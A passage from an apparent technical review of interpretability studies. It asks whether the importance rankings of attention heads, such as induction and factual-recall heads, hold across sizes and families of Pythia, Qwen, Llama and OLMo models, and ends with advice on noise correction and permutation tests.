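Xu used attention to screen for induction heads in models of several sizes. In each test sequence, a pair of random tokens appears once and the first of the two appears again at the end, so the model should predict the second. A head passes the screen if it attends to the second token at least 50 times as much as it would if it spread its attention evenly. In sequences of 256 tokens, this is about a fifth of the head's attention. Xu then ablated the selected heads together.

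Xu summarises the result as a circuit of three to six induction heads that every tested model needs. The figures for the Pythia models are more varied:

| Model | Total heads | Heads ablated | Share of heads | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 2 | 1.4% | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.05% | 0.25% |

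Accuracy is low even in the intact models, because they have to predict a random token exactly. Ablating the heads still removes nearly all of that accuracy in each model, so they are necessary for this test.

The number of heads is less consistent. Pythia-410M needed 11, well above the range of three to six. Xu chose the two heads in Pythia-160M by their main role rather than by screening every head, so that circuit may be incomplete. The other two models went through the same screen, and their circuits contain similar shares of the heads (2.9% and 2.3%) but very different numbers (11 and 3). This again fits a fixed share better than a fixed number, though two models are too few to be sure. Xu's argument that the number grows more slowly than the pool of heads relies partly on two models outside the Pythia family, which need three and four heads out of 256.

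The screen's threshold also affects the number of heads. In Pythia-1B, lowering it from 50 times even attention to 30 times adds three heads and reduces the remaining accuracy from 0.25% to 0.05%. Lowering it to 10 times gives a circuit of 11 heads, or 8.6% of the model's heads, and reduces the remaining accuracy to 0%.

If a larger model spreads a role over more heads, each of those heads could rank lower even if the role remains just as important.

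#### The share of specialised heads

Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function, whatever the model's size. Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs were over training, then counted those at the top of each ranking that clearly fit one of six attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the first token of the text.

| Model | Heads examined | Share of examined heads that fit a pattern | The same heads as a share of all heads |
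|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 30 of 144 | 93% | 19.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 30 of 144 | 90% | 18.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 80 of 384 | 81% | 16.9% |

Much of this consistency comes from the method. Xu examined 20.8% of the heads in each model, so the share found to fit a pattern could not exceed that. It falls between 17% and 19% whenever roughly four-fifths to nine-tenths of the examined heads fit. The table does not show how many lower-ranked heads would also fit. The models also differ in size by a factor of only about three.

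A second count avoids this limit. Xu measured each head's attention to the induction position and counted the heads that exceeded a noise threshold, set at the 99th percentile of attention to randomly chosen positions. The share of heads above the threshold was 18.1% in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M. In three models with about a billion active parameters, however, it was 25.8% in Pythia-1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model.

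Xu therefore limits the claim to models within a family. But Pythia-1B is in the same family as the 160M and 410M models, so by this count the share is stable only between two sizes of Pythia. This count also covers just one kind of attention, while the first covers six. Its agreement with the first count may be a coincidence.

### Where the important heads are

Relative depth is more stable, at least for some roles. Each of these three Pythia models has a head that attends almost entirely to the previous token. Counting layers from 0, the strongest such head is in layer 3 of 12 in Pythia-160M (25% of the way through the network), layer 5 of 24 in Pythia-410M (21%) and layer 3 of 16 in Pythia-1B (19%). Induction heads are more scattered. The two that Xu ablated in Pythia-160M are at 42% and 67%, and the three in Pythia-1B are at 25%, 44% and 44%.

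Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, provide broader causal evidence from 20 models in six families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They had each model complete passages it had memorised from its training data, ablated one head at a time, and measured how far the next 32 tokens departed from the memorised text. Within a family, important heads were distributed similarly across the layers at different model sizes.

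This study matches the distribution of importance by layer, so it doesn't show that any particular head keeps its rank. The ablation may also change in meaning with model size, because Chen and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. If the outputs point in unrelated directions, that average is about 30% as large as a single output in Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, but only about 16% as large in Pythia-12B, which has 40. The replacement would therefore be closer to zero ablation in the larger model.

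In the Qwen3 family, the heads selected for ranking search results are in later layers in the 4B model than in the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but the difference shrinks when depth is measured relative to the number of layers. *HeadRank* (2026) selects eight heads in each model, using a score that involves no masking. After the models had some further training for this task, the selected heads were in layers 11–16 of the two smaller models and layers 15–24 of the 4B model. *HeadRank* concludes that larger models handle retrieval in deeper layers. But the smaller models have 28 layers and the 4B model has 36, so the ranges are 39–57% and 42–67% of the depth, which overlap considerably. Five of the 4B model's heads, in layers 21–24, are still relatively deeper than any selected in the smaller models.

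Two studies of attention that did not use ablation also found a link with depth. Bali and colleagues mapped heads from models with different numbers of layers by similarity, and heads at similar relative depths clustered together. Maiorca and colleagues compared attention profiles by depth and found an average correlation of 0.78 within families. Profiles of the same model from two halves of the documents had a correlation of 0.99, so the choice of documents explains little of the difference between models. When they used the size of each head's output instead, the correlation within families rose to 0.88. Both within-family correlations include pairs that differ in version as well as pairs that differ in size.

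The evidence therefore supports the view that heads with the same function sit at a similar relative depth in models of different sizes within a family, more clearly for previous-token heads than for induction heads. This narrows the search for a matching head to part of the network, but that part can still contain dozens or hundreds of heads.

### Whether the order stays the same

Xu's ranking by variety of output roughly suggests how the order might change with model size. In Pythia-160M, two of the top 30 heads were mainly induction heads. In Pythia-410M, only one of the top 80 was. Of the 11 heads that passed the induction screen in Pythia-410M, three were in the top 30. Ablating the top six heads reduced induction accuracy by only 43%, compared with 100% for the 11 heads from the screen. Induction heads were still necessary in the larger model, but they were less prominent in the ranking.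 This ranking measures general specialisation, so a ranking by mask score or causal effect might behave differently.

A ranking method can work at many model sizes even if the order of the heads changes. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. The task was to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers ranked each model's heads by patching effect, either exact or estimated, and removed the highest-ranked heads first. Over the first 30% of heads removed, this hurt every model more than removing the same number of random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 of 5,120 heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the chance level of 25%.

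This supports using patching scores across a wide range of model sizes. But Pinier and colleagues compared models by the percentage of heads removed, without matching heads between them, so two models could have the same ablation curve even if their highest-ranked heads were of entirely different kinds.

All 17 models had heads that attend mainly to the element that occurs only once in a pattern. On average, removing the heads that best fit this profile did less damage than removing random heads. Larger models were not always better at the task. Qwen2.5 scored 74.5% at 32 billion parameters and 54.0% at 72 billion, so an equal drop in percentage points would remove a larger share of the bigger model's performance.

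Pruning studies usually compute new scores for each model, so they rarely need to compare rankings between sizes. *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026) tests whether scores transfer between amounts of pruning. When 25% of a model was removed using scores computed for 35% removal, the pruned model kept 74.24% of its original performance on average, compared with 74.41% using scores computed for 25%. The scores are therefore not very sensitive to how much of the model is removed, but this comparison doesn't test whether they would carry over to a larger model.

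Whether matched components keep their importance order as a model grows is still an open question. No one seems to have published a rank correlation between the mask or pruning scores of two sizes of one family, with a stated rule for matching their components. This appears to be true of structured pruning, which removes whole heads, blocks or layers, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It also appears to be true of mixture-of-experts models, though the evidence there is thinner, and a comparison would also need a way to match experts. Venkatesh includes several sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5, but mainly to separate the effect of attention design from that of size.

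Isolating the effect of parameter count would take more than one training run at each size, because even separately trained copies of the same small model can rely on different heads. The amount of variation may also depend on size. Bali and colleagues found that middle layers were less stable in deeper models, but Maiorca and colleagues found that the total attention each token receives was more consistent across copies of larger models. They used ten copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, and the agreement of each copy with the average of the others rose from 0.78 at 14 million parameters to 0.94 at 410 million. Researchers could use those copies to measure the variation in causal rankings too, but only for models much smaller than those in current use.

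## What changes when the model family changes

Model families usually differ in attention design, training data, tokenizer and training recipe at once, and any of these differences could make their importance rankings disagree. Venkatesh argues that attention design matters most, because grouped-query attention confines a task to a few heads at any model size, while multi-head attention spreads it over many.

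### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh tested three sizes of Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, and three of Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), induction on random tokens, and recall of facts such as "The capital of France is". In each model, Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time in a greedy order and counted the ablations needed to remove 80% of the model's performance. Factual recall has one count for all the facts the model can recall and another for only the facts that all three models in its family can recall.

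| Model | Query heads | IOI | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M does worse than chance on the induction task, so only the two larger Pythia models are useful for that task. Excluding that case, Qwen2.5 needs fewer ablations than Pythia in every column.

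Model size also matters. On the facts each model answers correctly, the count for Pythia falls from 135 to 36 to 4 as the model grows, so the largest Pythia model is much closer to Qwen2.5-7B than to the smaller Pythia models. The count on the shared facts shows no such trend.

The location of the most important head also changes with size. For IOI, as Pythia gets larger, it moves from layer 8 of 12 to layer 12 of 24, then layer 16 of 32. Venkatesh describes this as a shift to deeper layers, but relative to the model's depth, the head moves earlier, from 67% to 50%, and stays there. In Qwen2.5 the move is much larger, from layer 23 of 24 in the smallest model to layer 0 in the other two, so no rule based on depth would match those heads.

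Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, because the top head for factual recall moves to layer 0 between the same two sizes. But each size has only one training run. Five of Xu's six copies of one small model relied on late layers and the sixth relied on the first layer, so a jump like this can happen without a change in size.

The number of ablations for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is also uncertain. The text of Venkatesh's paper gives eight, which would mean a sharp drop to one in the larger models, but the table gives one for all three sizes. Another result supports eight. Ablating all 28 query heads in layers 0 and 4 left accuracy at 12.7%, while the intact model knew 267 of the 493 facts, or 54.2%. If the 12.7% is also a share of all 493, ablating both layers removed only 77% of the performance, less than the table attributes to a single ablation.

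#### How many heads one ablation removes

In Qwen2.5, one ablation probably disables six or seven query heads. Venkatesh describes scoring each head separately, but also writes that ablating one key-value head disables a whole row of query heads. The paper doesn't link to ablation code that would show which heads each ablation disables.

A possible answer comes from the software Venkatesh used, TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and changing a model's activations. According to its reference page for this attention design, *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, the library keeps one set of keys and values per key-value head and copies them to the query heads later. The source lines in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/* show that the standard point for changing values comes before that copying, unless the user sets an option to ungroup the heads. Setting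 a value to zero at that point silences every query head that shares it.

The published rankings fit this explanation. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five highest-ranked heads for IOI all share one key-value head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, they are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which belong to the group of heads 6 to 11. If Venkatesh had ablated query heads separately, five neighbours from one group would be unlikely to take the top five places. Ablating the shared values gives every head in the group the same score.

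Counting silenced query heads changes the comparison:

| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5, if each ablation silences a group |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 to 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Induction | 22 and 28 | up to 14, 36 and 42 |
| Own facts | 135, 36 and 4 | 6 or 7, if one ablation is enough |
| Shared facts | 135, 50 and 93 | 6 or 7, if one ablation is enough |

On IOI, Qwen2.5 no longer looks more concentrated than Pythia, and on induction the two larger Qwen2.5 models may not either. Most of the difference on facts remains. The Qwen2.5 figures are upper limits, since a single query head might account for its group's entire effect. Testing this would require ablating each query head's output after the library has copied the values.

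Another weakness of the IOI scores is that the intact Pythia models have mean logit differences of only 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' prompts. Removing 80% of Pythia-160M's performance therefore means lowering its logit difference by just 0.23. Venkatesh also scored each head on only 20 sentences. The top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.772 on those sentences, while a separate check of the same head implies 0.535. For the top head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two figures are 1.860 and 2.398.

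#### Different prompts and different facts

Venkatesh gave Pythia the facts as sentences to complete, but gave Qwen2.5 the facts in a question-and-answer format. Changing the template can change the circuit within one model, so some of the difference between the families may come from the prompts.

Venkatesh also argues that grouped-query circuits are more stable, because Qwen2.5 has the same top heads for its own facts and for the shared facts, while the two larger Pythia models do not. But the two sets of facts are much more alike in Qwen2.5:

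| Model | Own facts | Shared facts | Shared as a percentage of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 84 | 92% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 84 | 32% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 84 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 230 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 230 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 230 | 70% |

Pythia-160M is the only Pythia model with two similar sets, and it needs 135 ablations for both. A fair test of stability would use sets that differ by the same amount in both families.

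Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of attention design would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The study therefore shows a difference between the two families, and attention design is one possible cause.

### Whether damage in the first layer is specific to a task

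In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for IOI and factual recall share a key-value head in layer 0. IOI requires copying a name from the prompt, while factual recall requires knowledge stored in the weights, so it would be surprising if both depended on the same specialised component. A simpler explanation is that all later layers use the output of layer 0, so removing much of it harms almost anything the model does.

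Venkatesh's controls show that the effect depends on the layer, since ablating a random head in a middle layer did no damage, but they don't test whether it depends on the task. That would require ablating the same key-value head and measuring performance on unrelated tasks or the loss on ordinary text. Li and Subramani ran a version of this test on circuits in other models and found that ablating a task's own circuit usually did little more damage than ablating another task's. Venkatesh's induction results don't test task dependence either, because heads for that task were scored by their attention instead of by ablation.

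Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, studied the first layer with two kinds of intervention. They treated all the attention heads in a layer as one group and the MLP block as another. For each group, they either set its output at the last token to zero or replaced it with its output on a similar prompt. If Y is the logit difference, the replacement score is

replacement score = average of (Y before − Y after)² / (2 × variance of Y)

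The deletion score uses the same formula with the output set to zero. If a group's replacement score is higher than its deletion score, replacing its output with the wrong content does more harm than removing it.

For factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block has the highest replacement score of all 24 groups. Zero ablation ranks it only 9th, and two other common methods rank it 11th and 13th. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top group by replacement is the first attention layer. The top group is in the first layer of both models but is a different type of component. Comparing only layers would miss this difference, and matching MLP blocks to MLP blocks would pair GPT-2's top group with a lower-ranked group in Qwen2.5.

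This result, which doesn't rely on zero ablation, supports Venkatesh's finding that the first attention layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B matters for facts. But the first layer's contribution may be quite basic. When Guo and colleagues took the replacement for GPT-2's first MLP block from a prompt about the same relation, such as another question about citizenship, the score fell from 0.214 to 0.081. When the replacement came from a prompt with the same subject, the score fell only to 0.172. Prompts about the same relation tend to end in similar words, so the block may mainly carry the wording at the end of the prompt.

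The first MLP block does not dominate every task in GPT-2 small. For IOI, replacement has its largest effects relative to deletion in attention layers 9 and 10, counting from 0. For induction, replacing the first MLP block breaks the model. In one prompt, the correct word fell from 1st to 3,408th place, and words from the other prompt moved to the top. Guo and colleagues exclude such cases, which they identify by a score above 1, because they are no help in understanding the task's mechanism. A large effect in the first layer can mean either that the layer carries information the task needs or that the intervention has corrupted the input to the rest of the network.

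### Families with the same attention design

If attention design were the main cause, families that share a design should have similar circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) allows a test of this, because all six of its models use grouped-query attention. The models answer yes or no to prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and each gets at least 98% right.

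The heads were ranked by running each model on a prompt with the two numbers swapped and restoring one head's original output at the last token. A score of 0.37 means that restoring the head's output recovered 37% of the difference in logits between the two prompts.

| Model | Query heads per key-value head | Top head | Relative depth | Top score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | layer 24, head 5 | 67% | 0.371 | 0.204 |
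| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | layer 18, head 15 | 64% | 0.217 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | layer 17, head 1 | 61% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | layer 22, head 5 | 61% | 0.332 | 0.168 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4 | layer 15, head 4 | 47% | 0.232 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2 | layer 25, head 8 | 60% | 0.083 | 0.070 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma distribute the work over many heads. If so, grouped-query attention is not enough to produce a concentrated circuit. The number of query heads per key-value head doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen3-4B has the same ratio as Llama, and Qwen3-1.7B the same ratio as Gemma.

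The scores support this conclusion for Gemma, where no head has much effect, but not for Llama. The score of Llama's top head is higher than that of the top head in Qwen2.5-7B. It is also 2.6 times as high as that of Llama's second-ranked head, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models.

The better evidence about Llama comes from the residual stream. Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the stream along the top two. In the Qwen models, the yes and no prompts were still mixed just before the top head's layer and separated just after it. In Llama they had separated by layer 13, two layers before the top head, and in Gemma they had partly separated by layer 18, seven layers before the top head. The top heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to amplify an answer that already exists. But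 the plots would miss a signal outside the top two directions, so they can't prove that the Qwen heads create the answer.

Even within the Qwen models, the circuits differ more than a comparison of their top heads suggests. The strongest connection that Bhardia and colleagues found between two heads had an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, one earlier head feeds two important later ones. The connections in Qwen3-4B are so weak that there is little reason to think it shares this structure.

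Ranking key-value heads by disabling their values can also hide large differences between the attention heads that share them. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, heads 0 to 7 share one key-value head, but head 5 has a score of 0.371, head 7 has 0.204 and head 0 has 0.073.

#### Two dense models and a mixture of experts

Models with multi-head attention can differ just as widely. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared three models. Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP experts.

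Xu looked for groups of heads that work together. For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded how much attention each head gave to the token it attended to most, then clustered heads whose attention tended to peak sharply for the same prompts. This step involves no intervention, so a cluster is only a guess at a circuit. Xu then ablated one cluster at a time and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of heads of the same size. A cluster passes this test, which Xu calls closure, if ablating it raises the loss and lowers both the accuracy and the logit of the right token, and at least one of these effects stands out clearly from those of the random sets.

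| Model and prompts | Heads ablated | Layers they span | Change in loss | Average change, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, induction | 5 | 1 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia-1B, induction | 25 | 7 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | 2 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia-1B, natural text | 9 | 4 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, 637 natural-text prompts | 22 | 8 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, the other 1,363 | 22 | 8 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

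All four clusters in the dense models pass, though Xu calls the result for Pythia-1B on induction weak. In OLMo 1B, ablating five heads in the first layer damages induction as much as ablating all 16 heads there. The induction cluster in Pythia-1B has 25 heads across seven layers. Both models use multi-head attention and are about the same size, so concentration can differ widely without a difference in size or the use of grouped-query attention. The comparison is rough because the clustering determined the number of heads, and Xu did not search for the smallest set that would do the same damage. Still, the OLMo 1B result shows that heavy reliance on the first layer isn't limited to models with grouped-query attention.

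For Pythia-1B on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00, but the loss barely changed. Xu infers that later layers partly make up for the missing heads. But a fall in one logit is hard to interpret alone, because lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The tiny change in loss implies that the overall level of the logits fell by about 2.95. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the cluster matters.

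In the mixture-of-experts model, clustering on all the natural-text prompts found almost nothing that matched known types of attention head. Xu suspected that how heads work together depends on which experts a prompt uses, so Xu sorted the prompts by their experts and clustered again. One group of 637 prompts then showed clear structure, much more than random groups of prompts did. But ablating the resulting cluster improved the loss, and did so more on prompts outside the group. Xu concludes that the cluster is not a circuit.

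There is some evidence that removing the heads did damage, however. On the 637 prompts, the right token's logit fell by 1.52, which meets Xu's own criteria for damage, although Xu describes it as the wrong direction. On the other prompts it rose by 0.24. The improved loss still makes it hard to argue that the model needs these heads. But Xu tested only one cluster in one mixture-of-experts model, and that cluster was larger and less distinct than the best ones in OLMo 1B. On induction, clustering worked about as well in OLMoE as in the dense models, but Xu did not ablate any of those clusters. The failure is a good reason to check clusters by ablation, but it is too little evidence for a general claim about mixture-of-experts models.

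### Comparing roles in Qwen2.5 and Llama

Groups of heads with the same role seem to transfer better between families than individual heads do. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) examines two roles in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Retrieval heads attend to a word in a long text as the model copies that word, and retrieval-transition heads attend to a word in one language as the model writes its translation in another.

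Both roles can be tested independently of performance on the final tasks. Patel and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text, asked about it, and measured how often each head attended most strongly to the relevant word. They then masked the 25 highest-scoring heads for each role and tested the models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-ProX) and mathematics problems (MGSM). The table gives accuracy averaged over languages.

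| Heads masked | Qwen2.5, multiple choice | Llama, multiple choice | Qwen2.5, mathematics | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 29.3% | 24.7% | 60.7% |
| 25 random heads | 36.1% | 25.5% | 23.3% | 52.0% |
| 25 retrieval heads | 28.8% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 38.9% |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 17.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |

In both families, masking retrieval-transition heads does the most damage, followed by retrieval heads and then random heads. But with only two roles to compare, their order had an even chance of matching across families by coincidence. The order also reverses in some languages. On Chinese multiple-choice questions, masking retrieval heads lowers Llama's score by 10.7 percentage points, while masking retrieval-transition heads lowers it by 6.7.

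Model families differ more in the size of the effects than in the ranking of the components. On multiple-choice questions, masking retrieval heads removed 21% of Qwen2.5's original accuracy and 59% of Llama's. Masking random heads also did more damage in Llama. It had little effect on average in Qwen2.5 but lowered Llama's mathematics accuracy by 8.7 points. The worst case was mathematics in Swahili, where Llama's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 27.2% with random heads masked and to 18.8% with retrieval heads masked, so most of the apparent effect of retrieval heads there could come from masking any 25 heads.

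Model families may also organise the roles of their heads differently. Patel and colleagues looked for retrieval heads in five languages. In Qwen2.5, 57.6% of the retrieval heads they found worked in all five, compared with 45.9% in Llama and 41.5% in Phi-3.5. Retrieval heads identified using English text would therefore cover retrieval in other languages better in Qwen2.5 than in the other two.

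### The same method can succeed with different heads

A ranking method can work across model families and sizes while finding different heads in each model. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave models long strings of symbols with 50 copies of B and 150 of C, or the reverse, and measured how swapping the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words. Neither answer is right, so the aim is only to find the heads that cause the shift.

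The method adds heads one at a time to build a set of up to 12. It favours sets that remove the shift when ablated and reproduce it when patched with average outputs from the opposite condition. In Pythia-410M, ablating these sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift, depending on the order of the symbols. The method also found effective sets in other sizes of Pythia, in GPT-2 and in Qwen3-4B-Base. Li and colleagues warn that these results do not establish that the models use the same heads, because they selected heads separately in each model and did not match them across models.

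The selected heads also change within Pythia-410M when the answer words change. When the researchers replaced the original answer words, "various" and "successful", with "yes" and "no" and selected heads again, the new and old sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.61. With "cat" and "dog", the overlap was 0.24. Two model families could therefore differ by this much just because a researcher used different answer words for each.

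The selected heads do matter for a related task in both model families. The researchers selected eight heads in each model with symbolic prompts, then ablated them while the model judged which of two statements had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. In an earlier run on Pythia-410M, ablating random sets from the same layers lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. However, the selected heads may help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the evidence. Eight heads are 2% of the heads in Pythia-410M and 6% of those in the other two models, so we can't use these drops to rank the models by how concentrated the task is in a few heads.

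### Overlap with induction heads after fine-tuning

Another way to compare families is to count the important heads that have a known role. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) counted the induction heads among the important heads of four models they had fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They scored edges with attribution patching, kept the top 400 and treated every attention head attached to one of those edges as important.

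The overlap between important heads and induction heads ranged from 0% to 16.66%. It was highest on question answering in GPT-2 small and both Llama models, and on translation in Qwen2-0.5B. The researchers suggest that answering questions about a text may use the same pattern matching as induction, but they note that the model and dataset also affect the result.

The overlap expected by chance gives a different picture. The table shows each model on the dataset where its overlap was highest.

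| Model | Total heads | Induction heads | Important heads | Reported overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 24 | 109 | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 62 | 162 | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 336 | 33 | 116 | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 61 | 227 | 4.3% | 4.9% |

Even these highest values are close to chance or below it. GPT-2 small seems to rely on induction heads about four times as much as Llama-2-7B does, but random sets of the same sizes would differ by a factor of three. In GPT-2 small, the top 400 edges involve 109 of the 144 heads, so almost any group of heads would overlap with those 109.

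The lowest overlaps may be more informative. On one sentiment dataset, GPT-2 small had 24 induction heads and 80 important heads. About 13 heads would be in both groups by chance, but the reported overlap of 1.96% corresponds to only two. Induction heads therefore seem to be unusually rare among the important heads for that task. On the same dataset, Llama-2-7B had no heads in both groups, compared with about five expected by chance. Both models may rely on other kinds of heads for sentiment, but the evidence is much stronger in GPT-2 small, which the raw overlaps of 1.96% and 0% don't show.

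## What a comparison across models can show, and how to design one

Claims that a ranking method works in several models, that components keep their rank across models, and that a particular feature makes rankings differ each need a different design:

| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and ablate components separately in each model | The method finds components that matter in these models | Whether the components correspond |
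| Compare rankings under a stated correspondence | Matched components do or don't keep their order in these models | What causes any difference |
| Compare models that differ in one feature, with several training runs each | The feature changes the ranking | Whether it does so at other sizes or with other data |

Xu's screen for induction heads illustrates the first design. Xu set the threshold on Pythia-410M, then checked it by ablation in three other models, where the selected heads accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect. This supports using the screen in all of them. But the best threshold ranged from 10–30 times even attention in Pythia-1B to at least 100 times in OLMo 1B. The models differ in training data and design, so the study can't show which of the two affects the threshold.

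A claim that a model's design causes a difference needs a control. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model with the compressed form of attention found in DeepSeek-V3. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12 of 24. Since earlier work had found such heads spread over several layers in multi-head models, they suggest that compression forces the heads into one layer. But they trained only one copy of their model, and no multi-head model on the same data for comparison. Xu's six copies of one small design differed in which layers held the heads they relied on, so a single copy is weak evidence for an effect of design. S and colleagues call their result an initial data point.

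Trott defines a model by its architecture, its initial weights and its training data. To test the effect of architecture, researchers should hold the data fixed and repeat the training from several sets of initial weights. They can't give a multi-head and a grouped-query model identical starting weights, because the key and value matrices have different shapes.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

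Suppose the matched components of two models have a Spearman correlation of 0.35. Repeated rankings of the first model correlate at 0.5 with each other, and repeated rankings of the second at 0.6. These two figures are the rankings' reliabilities. The standard correction for noise is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

which gives 0.35 / √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.64. Even two models with exactly the same true order would show a correlation of only about 0.55 here.

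The formula assumes that the errors in the two rankings are unrelated to each other and to the components' true importance. Using the same prompts in both models can violate this assumption. The repeated rankings must also vary in every way that adds noise to the comparison. If they differ only in the random seed for fitting masks, the correction leaves out noise from the choice of prompts. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. It also can't correct for wrongly matched components, which look like real disagreement between the models.

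The corrected correlation can be very uncertain. With 28 matched MLP blocks, a rough 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.03 to 0.64. After correction it runs from −0.05 to above 1, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement to perfect agreement. With 336 matched heads, the corrected interval is about 0.46 to 0.80. Neither corrected interval includes uncertainty in the reliabilities. If the reliabilities were 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 1.01.

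Reducing the noise is better than correcting for it. Averaging five independent rankings of each model would raise the reliabilities to 0.83 and 0.88, which should raise the observed correlation from 0.35 to about 0.55. If it doesn't, at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

To compare two designs rather than two particular models, researchers also need separately trained copies of each. If two copies of one design agree no better than two different designs do under the same matching rule, the difference in design probably isn't the cause of the disagreement.

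### Families as the sample

Using more prompts makes the ranking of components within one model more precise. But a claim that grouped-query attention generally concentrates tasks in fewer heads is about model families, so each family counts as one observation, however many prompts are used.

A permutation test shows how much evidence a given number of families can provide. It reassigns the labels "grouped-query" and "multi-head" in every possible way and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed difference. Three families of each design allow 20 assignments. Even if the designs separate perfectly, the real assignment and the one with every label swapped produce equally large differences, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20.

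| Families of each design | Possible assignments | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With four families of each design, the p-value falls to 0.03 only if every family of one design scores higher than every family of the other. In a test based on ranks, one pair of families in the wrong order raises it to 0.057.

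Venkatesh compared one family of each design, so this test could not provide evidence of a general difference between the designs. The three sizes within each family share a training recipe, so they don't count as separate families. Even if they did, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.10.

A low p-value would not identify the cause either. As Trott points out, developers release models for research or commercial reasons, so the available models are not a representative sample. Venkatesh notes that most deployed frontier models already use grouped-query attention or something similar. Multi-head families will therefore tend to be older and to have older training recipes.

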